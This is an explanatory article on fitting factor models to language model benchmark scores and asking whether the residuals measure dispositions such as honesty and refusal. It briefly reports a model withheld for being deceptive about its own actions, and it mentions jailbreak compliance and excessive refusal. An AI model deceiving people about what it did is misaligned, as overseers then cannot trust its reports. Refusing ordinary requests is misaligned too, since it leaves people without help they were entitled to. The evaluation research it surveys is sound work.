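# Factor models of language model benchmark scores and what the residuals reveal

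## What factors and residuals are, and why people want them

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measurements by a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study scores on mental tests. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. Each model also has a residual on each benchmark, which is its actual score minus the score predicted from its position on that factor.

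People are interested in residuals because some benchmarks are meant to measure something other than ability. Suppose a developer releases a model that scores 80% on a truthfulness test, where the previous model scored 70%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the new model is more inclined to tell the truth or just knows more and so makes fewer mistakes.

For example, scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often. Scores then rose again with still larger models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount this reversal in *The MASK Benchmark* and warn that developers often mistake truthfulness tests for measures of honesty. Their own benchmark compares what a model states under pressure to lie with its answer to a neutral question. On that test, larger models were more accurate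 but not more honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of passing off gains in capability as gains in safety.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (September 2026) lists advances in professional work, factuality, coding, computer use and alignment side by side, but these qualities do not always improve together. Later that month, the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*Новая модель OpenAI оказалась склонной к обману*). In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out complex tasks alone, but also more deceptive about what it had done. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use in Dutch government, found a weak positive relation between factuality and honesty overall, although GPT-5 had the highest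 factuality score and the lowest honesty score.

### Correlated tests and the general factor

A factor model is fitted to a score matrix, a table with one row per language model and one column per benchmark. The language models in the table are called the panel. A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together across the panel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that scores on the two benchmarks have no linear relationship.

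The English psychologist Charles Spearman studied tables of this kind in which each row was a schoolchild. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he first compared how well 24 village children could tell apart sounds, lights and weights with three people's judgments of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38. At a second school he had marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, and measures of pitch discrimination and musical talent. Every correlation was again positive, and the values fell into a nearly regular order. Pitch discrimination, for example, correlated 0.45 with mathematics, 0.54 with English, 0.65 with French and 0.66 with classics, and the school subjects' correlations with one another followed the same order. Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because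 all are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function".

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly across language models than across people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found only positive correlations among 12 tests across 591 models. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 for a newer set of benchmarks.

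The simplest equation that produces such a table has one factor:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

or, for model i on benchmark j,

z_ij = λ_j g_i + u_ij

Here z is a model's score on a benchmark after subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The general factor g is the model's standing on the one dimension that all the benchmarks share, also measured in standard deviations. The loading λ, which corresponds to Spearman's "saturation", is how strongly a benchmark's score depends on that dimension. The remainder u is the rest of the score. The equation assumes that remainders are unrelated to the general factor and to one another.

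Under that assumption two benchmarks correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. To see why, multiply the equations for two benchmarks and average over the panel. Every term that contains a remainder averages to zero, the average of g² is 1, and the product of the loadings is left. Four benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have these correlations:

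| Benchmark (loading) | B (0.8) | C (0.7) | D (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B (0.8) | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C (0.7) | | | 0.42 |

The values shrink from left to right and from top to bottom, much as Spearman's did. We can also work backwards from the correlations alone to the loadings, which makes the method useful because nobody observes g or the loadings directly. For benchmark A, the squared loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9.

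The squared loading is also the share of a benchmark's variance that the general factor explains. The general factor explains 81% of the variance in benchmark A, leaving 19% for everything else a score might reflect, including honesty. For benchmark D, it explains 36%, leaving 64%.

Suppose the truthfulness test has a loading of 0.8 and the new model is one standard deviation above its predecessor on the general factor. Capability alone predicts a rise of 0.8 on the test. If the actual rise is 0.9, only 0.1 is left to credit to honesty. If the actual rise is 0.5, the new model scores higher on truthfulness than its predecessor, but the rise is 0.3 less than the gain in capability predicts.

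Real tables never fit the one-factor equation exactly, as Spearman knew. When he compared two exercises in Latin with two in French, what the Latin exercises had in common correlated 0.86 with what the French ones had in common, whereas a single shared function would have given a correlation of 1. He took this to mean that about 74% was shared and the remaining 26% was specific to each language. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find honesty in benchmark scores, because if several benchmarks depend on the same disposition, their residuals should correlate with one another, as those of the Latin exercises did.

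### What the remainder contains

A residual is the part of a score that the general factor doesn't explain, and it mixes effects that are not equally interesting. Revelle and Condon's *Reliability from α to ω* gives the example of the questionnaire item "I enjoy a lively party." A person's answer depends on their extraversion, their mood that day, and what they take "lively" and "party" to mean. For benchmark scores, it helps to split the residual into a stable part specific to the benchmark, the effect of the test's format and scoring, and random error. Only the first of these could be a disposition.

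The stable part of a residual would appear again if someone tested the same model on new questions about the same subject in a different format. It could reflect a tendency to tell the truth, but it could also reflect a gap in medical knowledge or a particular talent for geometry, so stability alone doesn't show that the model has a disposition.

Format and scoring effects come from the way a test turns behaviour into a number. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results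 scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The choice of score also changed the apparent link with capability. F1 correlated 0.76 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe correlated only 0.16. Removing capability from these two scores would leave quite different residuals, even though both scores come from the same verdicts.

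Scores also depend on how questions are worded. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. A model can also score higher if test questions leaked into its training data and it memorised the answers.

Random error is the part of a result that would change on another try. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a chatbot that is asked the same simple arithmetic question a hundred times under identical conditions and gets most, but not all, of the answers right. The choice of questions adds to the error. If the truthfulness test in the opening example had 100 questions, the ten-point gain would have a standard error of about six points, so much of the gain could be due to luck.

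The components of a residual have to be identified in different ways. Repeating a test reveals random error, and Revelle and Condon note that without some form of repetition, specific variance and error are normally confounded. Format effects recur each time the test is repeated, so separating them from a disposition requires a second benchmark that measures the same behaviour in a different way.

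### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a disposition is what it tends to do among the things it can do. Much of the recent literature calls dispositions "propensities". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Its battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the tendency to make claims about subjects one knows nothing about.

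For honesty, the capability is knowledge, such as whether a model knows that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The disposition is whether a model that knows the figure states it or makes something up when writing for someone who would prefer a different one. A model can have either the knowledge or the honesty without the other.

With refusal, the capability is being able to carry out a request, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, and the disposition is whether the model declines. Tests can easily confuse the two. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, scores how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, counting models that complete less as safer. Of the 18 models they compared, the safest on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest result on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The score does not show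 whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed. Refusal is at least easy to recognise. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and machine judges agreed more closely about models' "guardedness", meaning caution and excessive refusal, than about any of the four other traits they rated.

There is a mathematical side to the distinction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, a family of models that predict each answer from the respondent's level on a trait and the properties of the question. For a capability, the standard formula is

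P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the respondent's level, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply success depends on the level, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. For a disposition they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Success is now likely only if θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the constant A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a respondent who is too reckless or too cautious won't choose it. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capability.

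The one-factor equation is a straight line, so a residual can only be high or low. A residual above zero on a refusal benchmark means that the model refuses more than its capability predicts, which may or may not be an improvement. A model that refuses too little will help a fraudster, and one that refuses too much will turn away a nurse with a question about overdoses. Honesty and refusal also don't form a single "safety" quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that strictness of refusal was almost unrelated to the factor behind TruthfulQA.

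### The proposal and what it requires

The proposal is to take the score matrix, estimate the general factor, subtract its contribution from an honesty or refusal benchmark, and treat the residual as a measure of the disposition. Much of its appeal is that it requires only arithmetic on existing scores, which cover hundreds of models, including some that nobody can run any more. The alternative is to design tests on which capability hardly matters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) did roughly this with 14 models. When given documents that contained the answer, the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time, yet their honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Something other than the ability to read off a fact therefore separates these models. As the paper acknowledges, a harder test of capability might still correlate with the honesty scores, so even careful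 test design does not remove the need to adjust for capability.

A residual can measure a disposition only if the baseline is sound. The baseline predicts a model's score from its general capability, size or release date. If it omits a variable that affects the score, the residual will include that variable's effect. In one of the groups Spearman studied in 1904, the correlation between sharpness of the senses and intelligence was −0.39 after he corrected for measurement error. Age was related to both, and when he removed its effect the correlation became +0.41. He acknowledged that the group was too small for either figure to mean much, but the change of sign shows that omitting one variable can reverse a result. For language models, the obvious candidate for such a variable is size, and Kearns argues that the general factor in some published analyses is largely a proxy for it.

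The remainder must also contain more than noise. This is hardest on the benchmarks that depend most on capability. Benchmark A has a loading of 0.9, so its remainder is 19% of the variance. If random error makes up 10% of the variance, which would be respectable for most tests, then more than half of that remainder is error. On benchmark D, which has a loading of 0.6, the same amount of error would be less than a sixth of the remainder.

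Finally, showing what the remainder means takes evidence from outside the scores being analyzed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked past the dominant dimension and found a second one, barely larger than random data would produce. The author first interpreted it as skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude", since the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's. Both descriptions fit the scores, and more analysis of the same scores would not settle which is better. Wang and colleagues did use outside evidence. After adjusting AgentHarm scores for academic knowledge, they compared them with a separate test of whether models give in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Across 19 models the correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to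 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement supports interpreting the adjusted score as willingness to comply with such requests, but not as a measure of general safety.

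## Assembling the scores and extracting the factors

Computing residuals requires a score matrix, which most researchers copy from a public leaderboard. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used scores from HELM, a Stanford University project that ran the same tasks on many models. Ilić and Gignac used the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked thousands of openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests current commercial and open models. For *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues instead ran 60 models on 44 tasks themselves, with three differently worded prompts per task.

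The results from before 2025 are now out of date. The strongest models in Burnell and colleagues' panel were two versions of InstructGPT from 2022, and Ilić and Gignac downloaded their scores in March 2024. But researchers still face the problems that both teams ran into when preparing and analysing the scores.

### Choosing models and benchmarks

A general factor depends on which models and tests are included, so a narrow set of tests can make it look stronger than it is. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, and their three composites of factual knowledge correlated 0.98 to 0.99 with one another. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a test that typical sets of benchmarks leave out, an image version of Raven's matrices, which is a classic test of abstract reasoning. Scores on it correlated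 only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to show that the true correlation is near zero (a 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7), but a high average on standard benchmarks doesn't guarantee a high score on this test.

The subject of a benchmark seems to matter less. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 covers 17 benchmarks and is based on rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact scores. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

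Epoch AI warns that some of this agreement comes from the wide range of model release years in the panel. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period that rankings can differ between benchmarks. In its newsletter, Epoch AI adds that the wide range of years helps explain why METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, correlate highly even though current models differ on them.

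A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.3 among models released in the same year. Average scores on both rise together from year to year, and the variance between years is three times the variance within a year. If we pool all the years, the correlation becomes

(0.3 + 3) / (1 + 3) ≈ 0.83

although the benchmarks agree no better about this year's models than before. A general factor from such a panel mostly describes progress over time. Someone who wants to compare the honesty of current models would do better with a panel from a short period, but will then have fewer models to work with.

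### Missing scores

Evaluators rarely run every benchmark on every model. They often stop using old benchmarks once new models get nearly everything right, and they don't run new benchmarks on old models. The resulting gaps are large and far from random.

One solution is to keep only models with complete scores, but this can remove most of the panel. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, was left with 96 of 421 model configurations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) had 19 models with scores on all five of its core benchmarks. The first principal component of those scores explained 90% of the total variance, but the core set included HumanEval, a programming test, and not MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The two correlated at only 0.04 among models with both scores. The first component might have explained less of the variance if more models had scores on both.

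Burnell and colleagues dropped HELM tasks that many models had not taken, along with some without a clear cognitive basis, leaving 27 of 34. They then kept only models that were missing scores on at most two tasks.

One can also calculate each correlation from whichever models have both scores. Epoch AI did this for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. A correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.98, so individual correlations based on so few models mean little, even if the median of many is informative. The correlations can also be inconsistent with one another, since each comes from a different set of models. If benchmark A correlates 0.9 with both B and C in a complete table, then the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62. When the correlations come from different sets of models, the one between B and C can be lower than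 that, and factor analysis of the resulting table can produce negative variances.

Finally, a researcher can fill in each missing score with a prediction from the model's other scores. This is reasonable for ranking models but poor for studying residuals. If the researcher predicts a missing honesty score from the general factor, the model's residual on honesty is zero by construction.

### Guessing and the logit

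Someone who knows nothing will get about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options. The usual correction is

corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing. A score of 70% becomes 40% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options, and 60% on HellaSwag, where it has four. It stays at 70% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers.

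By itself, this correction makes no difference to a factor analysis. It shifts and stretches all the scores on a benchmark in the same way, and correlations are unaffected by such changes. It does matter if the next step is to bend the scale, as the logit transform does:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit transform is useful because percentages are compressed near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41 on the logit scale, while a rise from 95% to 99% is worth 1.65 because it removes four-fifths of the remaining errors. If the success rate follows the S-shaped curve σ of item response theory, its logit is linear in ability, as the factor model assumes.

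Ilić and Gignac analysed plain percentages, so the relation between an easy benchmark and a hard one could be curved. The median model scored 82% on HellaSwag and 9% on GSM8K. Weak models could differ on HellaSwag while all scoring close to zero on GSM8K, and strong models could differ on GSM8K while all scoring near the top on HellaSwag. The two tests correlated 0.58, whereas HellaSwag and WinoGrande, with medians of 82% and 79%, correlated 0.95. Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, because the tests also differ in content. But a linear factor model fitted to curved relations can produce an extra factor that only separates easy benchmarks from hard ones. Epoch AI used rank correlations because of this kind of curvature.

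The logit exaggerates small differences between scores near chance level. On a four-option test, scores of 26% and 28% become 1.3% and 4% after the correction for guessing, and their logits are −4.3 and −3.2. That gap is as wide as the one between 50% and 75% on a test with open answers, although a two-point difference could easily be luck. A score at or below chance has no logit after the correction, so the researcher has to set a minimum or leave the model out.

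### Near-duplicate models

Many models on public leaderboards are slight variations on others. Some are fine-tunes, which are models trained further on extra data, and some are merges, which combine the weights of several models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models. A clustering algorithm removed redundant ones and left 2,680. Another 264 had since disappeared from the site, and one was a duplicate entry, which left 2,415. They then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and nearly the same name, which left 591. Selecting more leniently by hand, they kept 1,599. All three panels gave very similar results, which is reassuring, though related models don't always have similar names.

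Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call this problem pseudo-replication, and it makes estimates look more precise than they are. For a correlation of 0.73, the standard error is about 0.008 with 3,862 independent models. If those models were copies of 60 originals, the standard error would be about 0.06, eight times larger.

Near-duplicates can also create factors. If a developer releases a model that is good at mathematics and refuses many requests, and hobbyists upload 300 variations of it, mathematics and refusal will correlate across the leaderboard. That correlation comes from one developer's decisions and is weak evidence of how the two are related in general.

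### Principal components and common factors

Two families of methods can extract a general dimension from the finished table. They often give similar rankings of models but treat residuals differently.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores with the largest possible variance, then the one with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are the components, and the variance of each is its eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of one, so with ten benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to ten, and a first eigenvalue of 7.5 means that the first component explains 75% of the total variance.

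Common-factor analysis tries to explain only the variance that benchmarks share. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the method to the behaviour of AI agents, gives the model in its standard form:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Here R is the correlation matrix, Λ is the loading matrix, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of each benchmark's uniqueness, the variance it shares with no other benchmark. The rest of a benchmark's variance is its communality, the sum of its squared loadings.

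Principal axis factoring, which Maimon and colleagues and Haznitrama and colleagues used, estimates the communalities by repetition, since they aren't known in advance. It first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table with a guess at each benchmark's communality. It then extracts factors, calculates new communalities from the loadings, and repeats until the values settle. Maximum likelihood, the main alternative, searches for the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable.

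The four benchmarks from the introduction, with true loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, show the difference. Common-factor analysis recovers these loadings exactly. Principal component analysis of the same correlations gives a first eigenvalue of 2.69 and the following results:

| Benchmark | Factor loading | Component loading | Variance left by the factor | Variance left by the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
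| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 19% | 20% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 36% | 27% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 51% | 36% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.73 | 64% | 47% |

The component explains 67% of the total variance and the factor 57.5%, because the component includes some of the variance unique to each benchmark. This affects benchmark D most, removing about a quarter of its residual variance. D depends least on the general factor, so we would hope to see a disposition most clearly in its residuals. The two methods give more similar results as the number of benchmarks grows and the correlations between them strengthen.

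Maimon and colleagues compared the two methods on their own data and prefer common factors to components. The two methods' rankings of models on matching dimensions correlated only 0.49 to 0.73. The average of their eight factor scores correlated 0.73 with the ratings of 13 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, while the average of the component scores correlated only 0.28. But a plain average of the task scores correlated 0.86, so this is weaker support for common factors than it seems. Zhu gives a stronger reason to prefer them, which is that components mix shared and unique variance, and researchers need to separate the two to study what benchmarks measure. The mixing is less of a problem when the aim is prediction, as in Ruan and colleagues' work on observational scaling laws.

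After extracting the loadings, the researcher has to estimate where each model stands on the factor. The common regression method gives the most weight to the benchmarks with the highest loadings. In the example, the weights are 0.55 for benchmark A, 0.26 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.11 for D. The estimate correlates 0.94 with the true general factor, but it depends heavily on benchmark A, so any leaked questions or scoring quirks in A also affect it.

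### Rotation and the bifactor model

With two or more factors, the correlations alone don't determine the loadings, because rotating the axes changes the loadings but reproduces the correlations equally well.

Suppose half the benchmarks test mathematics and have loadings of 0.8 on a general factor and 0.3 on a second one. The other half test reading and have loadings of 0.8 and −0.3. We would naturally describe this as a strong general factor plus a weaker contrast between mathematics and reading. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.78 and 0.35, and the reading benchmarks have loadings of 0.35 and 0.78. There now seem to be a mathematics skill and a reading skill, and no general factor. Every benchmark has a communality of 0.73 in both cases.

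Varimax, the most common rotation, would produce the second description. It maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, which favours factors on which some benchmarks load highly and others hardly at all. This works against a general factor on which all benchmarks load highly. Varimax also keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblimin, which Burnell and colleagues used, lets them correlate, so a general dimension can still appear as correlations between factors. Their comprehension factor correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated 0.22.

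A bifactor model keeps the general factor and adds factors for groups of benchmarks:

z_ij = λ_j g_i + κ_j s_i + u_ij

Here s is a group factor, such as mathematics, and κ is the benchmark's loading on it. Benchmarks outside the group have a κ of zero, and s is uncorrelated with g. This form is the most useful for studying residuals. An honesty factor would be an s on which several honesty benchmarks load, separate from both capability and the peculiarities of any one test.

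Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model after other models failed. They had expected four group abilities under a general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. The final model had a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading. They also had to let the residuals of three pairs of tests correlate, and they added one of these correlations only after a diagnostic suggested it. Changes of this kind can fit chance patterns in the data.

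In this model, the general factor explained 65.6% of the total variance. They also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This statistic is the share of variance in the summed score that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the summed score

In the four-benchmark example, the loadings sum to 3.0 and the variance of the summed score is 10.7, so omega is 9 / 10.7 = 0.84. This is higher than the 57.5% of variance that the factor explains in the separate benchmarks, because their peculiarities cancel out when the scores are added. Ilić and Gignac's published loadings and correlations give about 0.87 in this formula with equal weights, so their 0.94 probably depends on details of the calculation. With either figure, an average score measures the general factor well, although the factor leaves about a third of the variance in individual tests unexplained.

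### Counting the factors

The oldest common rule is Kaiser's, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. The idea is that a factor should explain more than a single benchmark does. The trouble is that random data also produce eigenvalues above 1. For pure noise with n models and p benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

(1 + √(p/n))²

The largest eigenvalue expected from random data is 1.6 for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but 3.4 for 60 models and 44 benchmarks. A random table of the second size would have more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, the threshold in Kaiser's test.

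Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, deals with this. The researcher generates several hundred random tables of the same shape as the real one and calculates their eigenvalues. If the first real eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables, the researcher keeps the first factor. The researcher then compares the second eigenvalues in the same way, and continues until a factor fails the test. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component was a borderline case by this rule.

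The rule can also miss real factors when the general factor is very strong. Suppose the first component in a table of ten benchmarks takes 7.5 of the ten units of variance, leaving 2.5 for the other nine components. With 156 models, the second eigenvalue of a random table is about 1.3, so a real second component would need more than half of that 2.5 for the rule to count it. A disposition that affected two or three benchmarks could easily fall short, so finding only one factor doesn't mean that the residuals are noise.

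Some papers, including *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, compare eigenvalues from tables with communalities on the diagonal. With enough models, random data then produce values near 0 rather than near 1, so smaller factors can pass. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) applied Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis to five leaderboards. The two rules agreed on three, but on the Open LLM Leaderboard and the Danish part of ScandEval, a set of Scandinavian language tests, Kaiser's rule gave one factor and parallel analysis gave two.

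Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) measure improvement over a model in which nothing correlates, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and SRMR is the typical gap between the actual and reproduced correlations. Ilić and Gignac treated values up to 0.08 as acceptable for both RMSEA and SRMR.

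In their data, the approaches gave different results. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but the one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.814. A two-factor model raised the TLI to 0.870 but had a loading of 1.07, a sign that the solution was unstable. The bifactor model reached a CFI of 0.984, a TLI of 0.977 and an SRMR of 0.025, though its RMSEA of 0.089 was slightly too high. These results are compatible, and both kinds of evidence matter when looking for dispositions. Parallel analysis tests for another factor large enough to stand out from noise across the whole table, while the fit indices are affected by any remaining correlations, even between two tests.

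### Why the published counts differ

Studies can report the variance a factor explains as a share of total variance or of common variance, so their percentages may not be comparable. Holm and colleagues tested 83 models on eight Danish tasks and found that one principal component explained 75% of the variance. In their abstract, they report that one factor explains 95%. Both figures come from the same scores. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 5.9 and the second 0.3. Dividing 5.9 by the eight tasks gives 74% of the total variance. Dividing it by 6.2, the sum of the two eigenvalues, gives 95% of the common variance. The first factor's share of common variance also depends on how many factors the researcher extracts, and is always 100% if there is only one.

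The result most favorable to a single factor comes from *metabench* (ICLR 2025). It used results from more than 5,000 models to select under 3% of the 28,632 questions in six benchmarks. From these questions it reconstructed a model's total score with a typical error of 0.58 percentage points. The abilities it estimated for the six benchmarks shared a single common factor, whose rank correlation with the total score was 0.94.

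| Study | Panel | Method | Factors and how chosen | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (history) | 29 models, 27 tasks | Maximum likelihood, oblimin | 3, by balancing fit and simplicity | 82% of total variance by all three (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac (history) | 591 models, 12 tests | Bifactor | 1 general and 1 group factor, by fit | 65.6% of total variance by the general factor |
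| Holm and colleagues (history) | 83 models, 8 Danish tasks | Common factors | 1, by Kaiser and parallel analysis | 74% of total variance; 95% of common variance |
| *metabench* | Over 5,000 models, 6 benchmarks | Common factor of estimated abilities | 1 | No share of variance; 0.94 rank correlation with total score |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Principal axis factoring, varimax | 8, by Kaiser and an 85% threshold | At least 62% of each task's total variance by all eight |
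| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | 1, by parallel analysis | 75% of total variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 1, by Kaiser | 90% of total variance |

The difference between Maimon and colleagues' eight factors and Haznitrama and colleagues' one is smaller than it looks. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed for 85% of the variance. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, parallel analysis would probably have kept fewer. Maimon and colleagues also used a much wider range of tasks, from sentiment analysis to summarising news, and applied varimax, which divides any general factor among the others. Some of their factors are weak. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor they call social and ethical judgment, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in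 any task.

They defend using eight factors by showing that the factors barely changed when they left out one task at a time, and changed only modestly when they removed 30% of the models. The first result shows that no single task is responsible for the solution. But most of the data stayed the same in each trial, so a pattern due to chance could also survive. A new panel of models would be a better test.

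Haznitrama and colleagues used ten demanding benchmarks of the kind that developers currently advertise, including tests of graduate science, programming and agentic tasks. We would expect a single factor from such a selection. Loadings ranged from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 on the science test GPQA Diamond, so the factor leaves 41% of the variance unexplained in Humanity's Last Exam and 11% in GPQA Diamond.

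Burnell and colleagues' three factors depend heavily on the models and tasks of the time. Several HELM tasks measured how well a model predicted the next word in ordinary text. Training a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at this and better at answering questions, and their panel included models with and without such training. Instruction tuning correlated −0.50 with their language-modelling factor and 0.44 with reasoning. More recent panels seldom test raw text prediction, so this division can't appear in them. The reasoning factor also depended on very few models. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on it, and the next model scored 1.0. The fit was poor, as they acknowledge, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. They found much the same three groups of tasks with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, but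 it used the same 29 models.

The factors also depend on whether the researcher analyses whole benchmarks or separate questions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions from *metabench*, choosing that number because the result was stable and easy to interpret. Questions from GSM8K dominated one factor, HellaSwag and WinoGrande another, and TruthfulQA the third. If each benchmark has only one score, whatever is peculiar to TruthfulQA ends up in its uniqueness, but with many questions per benchmark it becomes variance that the questions share and can form a factor. The paper calls the TruthfulQA factor "misconception resistance", which sounds close to what we are looking for, but the factor could instead reflect the format and writing style that questions from one benchmark share.

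Almost every panel has a dominant first factor, but the number of smaller factors depends on the design. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the total variance, and parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. Kearns obtained five from parallel analysis of Open LLM Leaderboard scores.

### Noise in the rankings of 4,000 models

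Hardy and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate the general factor from other influences on leaderboard scores. They had answers, marked right or wrong, from more than 4,000 submissions to a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six benchmarks. There were too many questions to analyse at once, so they repeatedly analysed samples of them and combined the results.

The researchers compared six structures, including a single factor, six unrelated factors and a bifactor model with one specific factor per benchmark. To guard against overfitting, they tested how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bifactor model and the six unrelated factors both scored 0.95, though the bifactor model reproduced the correlations better. The single factor scored 0.90. A more flexible bifactor model, in which the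 specific factors could correlate, fitted the correlations slightly better than the first but scored only 0.77 on the held-out answers. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible models still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a proposed grouping of questions is real.

Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in benchmark scores. The contributor, which covers who submitted the model and related details such as its documentation, accounted for about 9%. The model's architecture accounted for 4%, and the type of tuning for 2%.

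Finally, they estimated each model's general factor while controlling for size, tuning and contributor, and compared the new ranking with the leaderboard's. The two rankings were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but differed at the very top. Of the models in the leaderboard's top 1%, which would be about 40, only one stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

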